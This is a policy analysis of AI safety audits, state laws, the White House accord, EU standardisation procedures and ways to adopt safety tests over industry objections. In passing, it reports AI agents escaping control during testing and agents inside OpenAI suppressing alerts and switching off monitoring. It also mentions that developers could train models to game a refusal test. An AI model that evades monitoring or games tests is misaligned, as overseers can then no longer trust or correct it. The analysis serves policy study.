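On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to hire outside auditors, and to have an independent board committee review the results. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

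According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before the company has set the standards they will check it against. Companies could also choose different minimums, which would make the audits hard to compare.

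### What the state laws require

Illinois has the strictest audit law. From 1 January 2028, the largest developers must have an outside audit every year and send the full report to state officials, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

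California regulates the auditors instead, under two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405 requires people who carry out audits under state law to register and remain independent of the companies they check. Neither bill requires developers to have an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). But having one may help a developer that is sued over harm from its model.

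Industry groups used the lack of agreed standards to argue against the Illinois and California bills. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Illinois would make auditors reach subjective judgments without established national standards (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

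The objection has some merit, because auditors with different criteria could reach different verdicts on the same developer. But if legislators accepted it, anyone who delayed a standard would also delay the law. Illinois legislators kept the audits in the bill after examining whether firms could carry them out, though they moved the bill's start date from 2027 to 2028.

### Which responses were already under way

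The Hugging Face intrusion cannot have prompted Illinois to act, because it began five days after Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's audit bill on 6 July. The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none on 27 May, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that, on the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the state laws.

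| Response | Date in 2026 | Kind | Does it bind developers? | Under way before the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audits | Signed 6 July | Law | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, complete |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September | Company decision | No | No |
| California auditor laws | Signed 9 September | Law | They bind auditors | Yes, as bills |
| Pledges of employee-like access | 12 September | Company promise | No | Outside reviews were, with less access |
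| California order to speed up the auditor laws | 18 September | Executive order | It directs state officials | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary agreement | No | No, but a June order had set up voluntary checks before release |
| California lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | Lawsuit | Only if a court rules against OpenAI | No |

The incidents may have helped California's bills pass, although the bills had been before the legislature since early 2025. The state government cited recent incidents as a reason for stronger checks, according to La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial*. Newsom's order of 18 September is better evidence that the incidents had an effect. In it, he brought some deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts to consider placing approved auditors inside AI companies.

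Outside evaluation also predated the summer's failures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. The failures probably helped turn these occasional reviews into longer stays with more access.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make resisting safety checks more expensive. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations and penalized both named defendants for each one, the total would be only $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

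### What changed in the standards bodies

As of early December 2026, no standards body or consortium is known to have changed a verification requirement, opened a project or altered a vote because of these incidents. The closest work started earlier. NIST began its initiative on AI agents in February, and the Appia Foundation launched in June to write criteria for assessors. European members approved EN 18286 in June, so its citation in October put an existing text into effect.

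If the summer's failures had a hidden effect, it was most likely on the draft European standard on risk management. Germany's consultation on the draft ran from 11 September to 11 November, when anyone commenting would have known about the failures. The comments and the result of the enquiry are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the failures changed a country's vote.

Five months is also too short for a new international standard. If a country had proposed an ISO project on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion, the usual 12-week vote would have ended on 13 October, and drafting would have started only after that. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the lack of a new standard, and slightly more from the lack of a publicly announced project, since there was time to approve one.

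The new laws could still affect later votes. Auditors who register in California must describe their procedures with reference to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. Under SB 813, they may also be able to reuse work done for ISO/IEC 42001. A weak standard could then become an easy way to meet the state's requirements, which would give developers a stronger reason to resist adding tests to it.

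### Failures that produced no rule

Repeated failures do not always lead to new rules. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, counted 281 combustible dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005. They killed 119 workers, and in 2006 the board recommended a national safety standard. In February 2008, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 more people. The House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a rule, but the Senate did not. The workplace safety agency started work on its own rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

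The dust explosions were scattered across many industries and years, and opponents could argue that companies only needed to follow the voluntary standards that already existed. Table-saw injuries were even more scattered, and they did not lead to a rule even though there were more than 50,000 a year.

A single shocking event can also fail to overcome a high voting threshold. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the US Senate despite winning 54 votes to 46, because it needed 60. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Many other mass shootings happened in between, so the number of failures alone does not explain the timing.

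These cases are easy to overlook because historians of regulation usually start with a rule and look back for the disaster that prompted it. Suppose 200 committees are each considering a safety test. Failures occur in the fields of 40 committees, and 10 of those (25%) adopt the test. Of the other 160, 32 (20%) adopt it. The failures raised the adoption rate by at most five percentage points. But a researcher who studied only the 10 committees that had a failure and then adopted a test would find that reform followed failure every time.

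In a field with many failures, reforms also often follow incidents by coincidence. If serious incidents happen at random about once a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one occurred in the 12 months before any given reform, even if incidents had no influence on the reform. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so almost any AI law could now appear to follow an incident.

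A fair test of whether failures change outcomes would start with a list of failures, chosen before anyone knew what followed, and compare the affected committees with similar committees that had no failure. For AI, researchers could record which drafts and votes were pending on 10 July 2026 and check what happened to each. They would also need to count the clauses that committees removed, because a failure can also make opponents of the requirements work harder.

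### Hasty rules and fading attention

Rules written quickly after a disaster can address the last failure and create another. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments moved to require enough lifeboats for everyone aboard. In July 1915, the *Eastland*, an already unstable excursion ship in Chicago, took on extra boats and rafts. Later that month it rolled over at its dock, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland* (1995) that the added weight was a main cause.

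A hasty AI rule could make a smaller version of this mistake. If legislators had responded to the July intrusion by requiring a test of every finished model before release, companies would have spent money on a test that, according to Apollo, would have missed the problem. A rule that covered only cybersecurity tests would leave out agents that a company uses for its own work.

Waiting has its own risk, because public attention fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how alarm and enthusiasm give way to a realisation of what a solution would cost, after which interest declines. If the 3% monthly chance of a law in the earlier example halves every six months, then in just under three months, about the length of one ISO enquiry, it falls below the 2.2% needed to make the developer settle. A developer that expected this and held out would be about 0.7 million worse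 off after three months than if it had settled at once. It would recover the loss by the sixth month and gain from waiting after that.

Fading attention threatens a company's promise more than a law. The Illinois audits will begin in 2028 unless legislators stop them, even if few people still remember the July intrusion. A company's promise needs continued support from its managers. Fading attention is one possible reason for the two months between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's narrower pilot, but giving outsiders access to secret systems also takes negotiation and security work.

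### Learning from near misses

Committees could act earlier if they learned from failures that happened to do little damage. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington, D.C., hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

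Partly in response, the US government set up a confidential system for reporting aviation hazards. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run it since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes do not qualify for this protection.

Suppose each escape by an AI system from a test environment has a one-in-50 chance of causing serious harm. A committee that waits for serious harm will see 50 escapes on average before it acts. If it acts after 10 reported escapes instead, there is an 82% chance that no serious harm has happened yet.

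Illinois will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only from 2028. In a September order, Newsom asked experts whether California should extend its reporting rules to loss of control, which suggests officials thought the existing rules might miss cases like the one in July.

The lawsuit against OpenAI shows both why such a duty is useful and why companies may resist it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But the state also uses OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control against it, so another developer could conclude that it is safer to keep fewer records. Aviation addressed this problem by protecting the people who report. If regulators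 protected AI companies by keeping their names secret, however, customers could not tell which developers had the most failures.

The number of reports would also be a poor way to rank developers on safety, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not. Even close monitoring can miss some incidents. California's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

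## Ways to adopt a requirement over objections

A committee can get past a blocking minority by changing its own rules, without waiting for an accident. If it fails to adopt a requirement, a government or large customer can act instead. Each of the main options gives power to a different party.

| Procedure | Veto point it weakens | Who gains power | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Repeated redrafting in the working group | Whoever prefers what happens when time runs out | Careless or unfinished texts |
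| Lower voting threshold | The enquiry and the formal vote | The majority | Outvoted firms may ignore the standard |
| Provisional specification that expires | The first vote | Supporters at first, then opponents when renewal is due | Firms may pay for a test that does not last |
| Neutral chair who decides | Agreement in the working group | The chair, and whoever appoints the chair | Members have less reason to adopt the result |
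| Public rules if the committee fails | Every stage inside the committee | The government | Less technical expertise and more political pressure |
| Mandate by a buyer or regulator | The whole standards body | The buyer or regulator | Covers only firms that need the contract or licence |

### Deadlines and lower thresholds

A deadline works best when missing it hurts the people who are stalling. In 1984 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste that firms wanted to bury. After 8 May 1990, firms could not bury any waste that still lacked a standard. Companies that might otherwise have gained from delay now needed the agency to finish, and it issued the last set of standards on the day of the deadline. The rush may have led to mistakes, because in 1992 a federal court struck down some of the standards for letting firms dilute certain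 wastes without removing enough of the toxic material.

ISO's 36-month limit has the opposite default, because a project that runs out of time can end. A committee could copy the American method only if a law or contract imposed something on developers in the meantime.

Lowering the voting threshold is simpler. If ISO raised its limit on negative votes from a quarter to a third, blocking a draft would take 11 countries out of 30 instead of 8. The EU made a larger change in 1987, when the Single European Act let governments pass most single-market laws by a weighted majority instead of unanimously. By the end of 1992, they had adopted about 90% of the roughly 280 measures the Commission had planned.

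The new threshold probably accounts for only part of the improvement. In 1985 the EU had also decided to keep technical details out of its product laws and leave them to CEN and CENELEC. Ministers no longer had to agree on how to test a toy or a machine, partly because committees at those two bodies now debated it instead.

### Provisional specifications

Opponents have less to lose from a text that will expire. Before its rules changed in October 2026, ISO could publish a "Publicly Available Specification" if a simple majority of the committee members who voted supported it. If 30 countries voted, opponents needed 15 votes to block it. The specification lasted three years, and the committee could extend it once, for up to three more. After that, the committee had to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

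HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health records, has tried the method on a large scale. In 2014 it published a data format called FHIR as a draft for trial use. Hospitals and software companies built products with it while HL7 released revised versions in 2015 and 2017. HL7 declared the core parts stable in the fourth release, at the end of 2018, and left many others in trial use.

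The trial gave HL7 evidence from real products that a committee could not have got by discussing the text. But FHIR is a compatibility standard, so companies had a commercial reason to try it. A provisional safety test would need some outside pressure to produce any results.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU tried letting neutral chairs decide the text of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs. More than 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants could comment on drafts and attend meetings, but they could not vote on the text.

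Work on the code started on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published it 283 days later, on 10 July 2025. That was 69 days after the deadline in the AI Act but about three weeks before the duties it supports began to apply. EN 18286 took more than four times as long from request to citation. However, the code mainly concerns a small number of companies and has a lower legal status than a harmonised standard. A developer can use the code to show compliance with the Act, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

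The Commission could also have written common rules itself if the chairs had failed to finish by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found the result inadequate. A company that disliked the draft therefore could not escape the duties by prolonging the consultation.

The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers must test these models themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test them. A developer can skip the outside tests for a given risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been adequately assessed. It can also skip them if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and cannot find one, but it must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

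The chairs changed this clause between drafts. The first draft, of November 2024, called for enough independent expert testing before release. The third, of March 2025, required an outside assessment of systemic risks, including tests of the model, except for models similar to safe ones or when assessors were in short supply. The final version kept the tests but dropped the duty to have outsiders assess the risks as a whole. An evaluator might now measure how often a model helps with a biological weapon without judging whether the developer's safeguards and plans are good enough.

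The drafts do not show who caused the change. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them better access than civil society groups had. Companies had influence even without a vote because the code was voluntary and the chairs needed them to sign it.

More than 20 companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The chairs had removed the companies' power to block the text, but each company could still decline to follow it. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way, which makes refusing less attractive than ignoring an ordinary voluntary standard.

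### Common specifications under the AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, the Commission can go further and replace a missing standard with its own "common specification". Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets two conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no European standards body accepted the request
- the standard missed its deadline
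- the standard did not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standard did not match the request

The second condition is that no standard covering the same requirements has been cited in the Official Journal and none is likely to be "within a reasonable period". The power also covers the duties of providers of general-purpose models.

The Commission must notify the committee of national governments overseeing standards policy that it considers the conditions met. It must also consult an advisory forum while drafting the text. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members of this forum, so the organisations that failed to deliver a standard can comment on its replacement.

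National governments then vote on the draft. It passes if at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. These thresholds are very similar to CEN's. But a blocking minority must include at least four countries, so Germany, France and the Netherlands, which could together defeat a standard at CEN, would need a fourth. Unlike at CEN, a government that abstains counts as not supporting the draft.

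Even four large countries might only delay the text. If there is no large enough majority for or against a measure that protects people's health or safety, the Commission cannot adopt it immediately but can take it to an appeal committee. The Commission may then adopt it unless governments representing the same majority vote against it in that committee, so opponents have to assemble the votes, as they do under tacit acceptance in shipping.

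A developer that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A developer may instead use another method if it can show that the method is at least as good. When the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the matching parts of the specification.

As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have adopted a common specification for AI. The missed deadline satisfies part of the first condition for most of the requested standards. The second condition is more doubtful, because JTC 21 is still working on the standards and the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. The Commission could justify deciding either way on whether a citation in, say, autumn 2027 would come within a reasonable period.

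EU medical law shows that common specifications can contain a demanding test. In 2022 the European Commission adopted common specifications for high-risk laboratory tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV. The maker of an HIV screening test must try it on at least 5,000 blood donors, and at least 99.5% of the uninfected donors must test negative. AI committees struggle to agree on this kind of sample size and pass mark. But laboratories had been measuring the accuracy of HIV tests for decades, and the EU had published earlier versions of the specifications since 2002. The Commission's legal power would not give it an equally well-tested method for AI.

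### Objections to the fallback

Standards bodies and some public authorities worry that the Commission will use common specifications too readily. According to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), ten EU laws on particular products or sectors already provide for them, and the Commission has proposed adding them to sixteen more. The Board objects that the proposal is vague about when the Commission may use them and does not clearly require it to consider a harmonised standard first.

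The European Commission (2025) presented the extension as a way to simplify compliance for businesses subject to several sets of product rules. Kommerskollegium accepts that companies without a harmonised standard often face expensive outside assessments, but it wants common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer rules on who takes part in drafting them. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, recalls in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that it has also criticised common specifications since 2024.

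Some legislation already sets tighter limits on common specifications. A text on electrical equipment, as summarised by the European Parliament, allows them only as a last resort for urgent concerns that other measures cannot adequately address. The Parliament could send the Commission a detailed explanation if it found a specification inadequate. The power to adopt common specifications would end once a revised regulation on standardisation took effect.

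A second objection concerns ISO and IEC's copyright in international standards, which world trade rules expect governments to build on. Kommerskollegium reports that nobody offered the Commission a harmonised standard based on an ISO or IEC text for citation between the 2024 court ruling on public access to harmonised standards and its own brief. During that period, ISO and IEC were fighting the Commission in court. Two of the delayed AI drafts, on the details of logging and the accuracy of language systems, come from ISO and IEC. If the dispute continues, the committees could finish both drafts and European companies could still lack a presumption of conformity.

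Supporters of the fallback reply that it may rarely be needed. If a company knows that the Commission will write the rules after a missed deadline, stalling no longer preserves the status quo. The deadlock model supports this argument, because adding a neutral member who steps in after a set period improved the result even when that member chose at random.

But the threat can make the other side less willing to settle. Suppose a test's supporters rate the committee's compromise at 6 out of 10, the Commission's probable text at 8 and no rule at 3. If the Commission has a 50% chance of acting, waiting is worth 5.5 on average, and they accept the compromise. If the chance is 80%, waiting is worth 7, and they wait. They settle only if the chance is below 60%. Opponents who think they can lobby the Commission successfully may also prefer to wait.

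A threat of legislation also achieves little if nobody believes it. Phone manufacturers took part in voluntary talks for years under such a threat without all adopting the same connector. In 2009 the main manufacturers agreed with the European Commission to use a common charger, but the agreement let a company keep its own connector if it offered an adaptor. The agreement expired in 2014, and the Commission found the industry's next offer inadequate. In 2022 legislators required USB-C connectors on new phones from the end of 2024.

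### The proposal of 6 October 2026

The Commission wants to make the fallback part of a general reform. According to EUbusiness, its proposal for a new standardisation regulation includes clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarifies when common specifications can be used as a "targeted fallback measure". Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes the deadlines as binding and says the Commission would track progress on a digital platform. Committees would therefore face a consequence for missing a deadline if the Commission were willing to write a specification each time.

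The proposal would also let "interim deliverables" support a claim of conformity while a committee finished the full standard. An AI company could then rely on a provisional robustness test before JTC 21 had settled the other clauses, and opponents could delay only the clauses still in dispute. But if companies received the full legal benefit from an easy interim text, they would have less reason to help finish a harder one.

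Two further changes would reduce the dependence on CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission could make more use of outside technical specifications, subject to conditions and safeguards, and other standards organisations could contribute when the need was urgent or highly specialised. Eunews reports that the Commission could send some requests to these organisations after consulting the three official bodies. A consortium's test might then gain legal force in Europe without JTC 21 having to develop it again. The consortium's voting rules would matter more, as would who can afford to join.

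People already involved in standardisation have cautiously welcomed the October proposal. At an event in Vienna, reported in Austrian Standards' *Wie Standards über Europas Zukunft entscheiden* (2026), Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, defended it by saying that standards must be available when people need them. Valerie Höllinger, chief executive of Austrian Standards, said at the same event that the reform should avoid fragmentation and over-regulation.

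In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business association SMEunited warns that the proposal could reduce smaller firms' role to supporting EU legislation. In December, SMEunited and two other small-business groups used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to welcome the proposal's aims but ask for stronger representation. The consumer organisation ANEC says faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and it wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights.

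The reform would probably come too late for the first high-risk duties under the AI Act. Parliament and the member states still have to examine it, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* in The Brussels Times. The current regulation took almost 17 months to go from proposal in 2011 to adoption in 2012. At the same pace, the new one would be adopted in early 2028, a few months after the duties begin for uses such as recruitment.

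### Where the six years go

The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and save companies €300 million a year. It completed its impact assessment at the end of May, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. The six-year figure is probably the 6.1-year average for 2024 from the Commission's earlier evaluation of the current law. That average covers only harmonised standards, which make up about 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*.

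CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* breaks down the eight-year average that speakers had mentioned in a European Parliament discussion.

| Phase | Average time in 2024 | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | Commission |
| Drafting | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if based on an ISO or IEC text | CEN and CENELEC, with checks by the Commission's consultants |
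| Offering the published standard for citation | 0.3 years | CEN and CENELEC |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 0.9 years | Commission |

CEN and CENELEC use these figures to argue that they account for only about half of the total time. Their share is slightly higher, at 3.4 of 6.0 years (57%) for a European draft and 4.7 of 7.3 years (64%) for a draft based on an international text.

Voting is not listed separately and probably falls within the drafting phase. A 12-week enquiry and an eight-week formal vote take almost 0.4 years, or about 6% of the 6.1-year average. Abolishing both would still leave the process 1.7 years longer than the Commission's target. CEN and CENELEC now offer each standard for citation as soon as they publish it, and the Commission's citation time fell to 0.7 years in 2026. Together these changes save about half a year, more than abolishing the enquiry and formal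 vote would.

Most of the remaining reduction would have to come from drafting or from the Commission's preparation of requests. CEN and CENELEC blame the delay on the extra checks that harmonised standards go through, noting that ordinary European standards take only 2.6 years to draft, or 2.7 if they come from ISO or IEC. The comparison suggests that the checks are slow but doesn't prove it, because harmonised standards also have more legal force, which gives members more reason to fight over them. Companies at the IETF similarly took longer over standards than over documents nobody had to follow.

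EN 18286, the first AI standard, took about 3.4 years from the first request to citation, less than the 4.3 years an average European draft takes once the request exists. The original deadline for the AI standards would have required JTC 21 to work about twice as fast as usual, on a less mature subject. The Commission could repeat that mistake if it sets a new legal deadline without allowing for the testing a new method needs.

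### Mandates by buyers and regulators

A large buyer can require a test without asking a standards committee. Since October 2014 the British government has required suppliers on certain contracts involving sensitive information to hold a cybersecurity certificate called Cyber Essentials. The basic version relies on a self-assessment, and the more demanding one adds technical tests by an outside assessor. A supplier that refuses both cannot bid for those contracts.

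A buyer may take years to impose a requirement even when its suppliers have no vote, as the US Defense Department did with cybersecurity. The department had relied on contractors to assess their own compliance with its rules, and in 2019 it announced a programme to have outsiders certify it. Contractors complained about the cost, especially for small firms. In 2021 the department simplified the programme and let more companies assess themselves. It started adding the requirement to contracts in November 2025, six years after the announcement.

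A government could make a safety test a condition of its contracts with AI developers, but its influence depends on how much they want its business. It would also need an existing test or the staff to write one. A regulator can require the test from every developer that needs its permission to sell a product, but it first needs legal authority, which opponents can fight in the legislature.

### A provisional test of refusals

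Suppose a 30-country committee has been arguing over the earlier example, a test of whether models refuse to help make biological weapons. It could combine several of these procedures in a two-year trial. A law or a group of large buyers would have to require developers to take part.

1. The committee adopts the test by simple majority, with 20 countries in favour and 10 against. Its text names the developers covered and the results that would justify keeping the test.
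2. For the first 12 months, developers run the test and report the results, but there is no pass mark. Three independent laboratories repeat it on the same versions of the models, and on some models with their safeguards removed.
3. The laboratories publish how often they disagreed, how many models without safeguards passed, how many reliable models failed and what each test cost.
4. For the next 12 months, a pass mark applies. The committee corrects any faults the laboratories found.
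5. The requirement expires after 24 months unless a simple majority renews it.

Sincere objectors asked for evidence that the method works before it becomes permanent, and the trial gives them that. It also lowers the expected cost to a reluctant developer of losing the first vote. If the test costs that developer 1.5 million a month, a five-year requirement would cost 90 million. The two-year trial would cost 36 million, and a 60% chance of a three-year renewal costing another 54 million brings the expected total to about 68 million.

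The developer still has 54 million at stake in the renewal vote, so it may save its effort for that. Under ISO's usual limit on negative votes, the 10 countries that lost the first vote could end the requirement because they have a third of the votes, so the example uses a simple majority for renewal too. Even then, the opponents need to persuade only five supporters to switch, since a tie would let the requirement expire.

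The committee could instead make renewal automatic if the published results met the criteria it set at the start. That would remove the opponents' advantage at the second vote, but they would fight harder over the criteria at the first one.

### How opponents could weaken the trial

Developers could weaken the trial by withholding models. If the laboratories test 59 models without safeguards and the test catches all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such models. If developers supply only five and the test catches them all, the miss rate could still be as high as about 45% at the same confidence level. Opponents could then argue, correctly, that nobody had shown the test to be reliable. Requiring each developer to supply models would help, as would publishing the names of those that refused.

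A lenient pass mark is harder to detect. If the committee sets the limit at the failure rate of the worst model on the market, every developer passes and the published figures look excellent. The laboratories should therefore publish each model's failure rate, name and version. Developers may agree to publication only if names are left out, which would let researchers judge the method but prevent customers from comparing suppliers.

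Companies could also train their models to refuse the requests in the test and little else. Keeping the requests secret and replacing some each month would make this harder, but whoever chooses them might need to be independent of both the developers and the campaigners who want the test.

Finally, opponents could go to court. If a judge suspended the requirement for a year, half of the 24 months would pass without results, and the committee would have little evidence to support renewal. The text should provide that the 24 months begin when the first laboratory completes a test and pause during any suspension.
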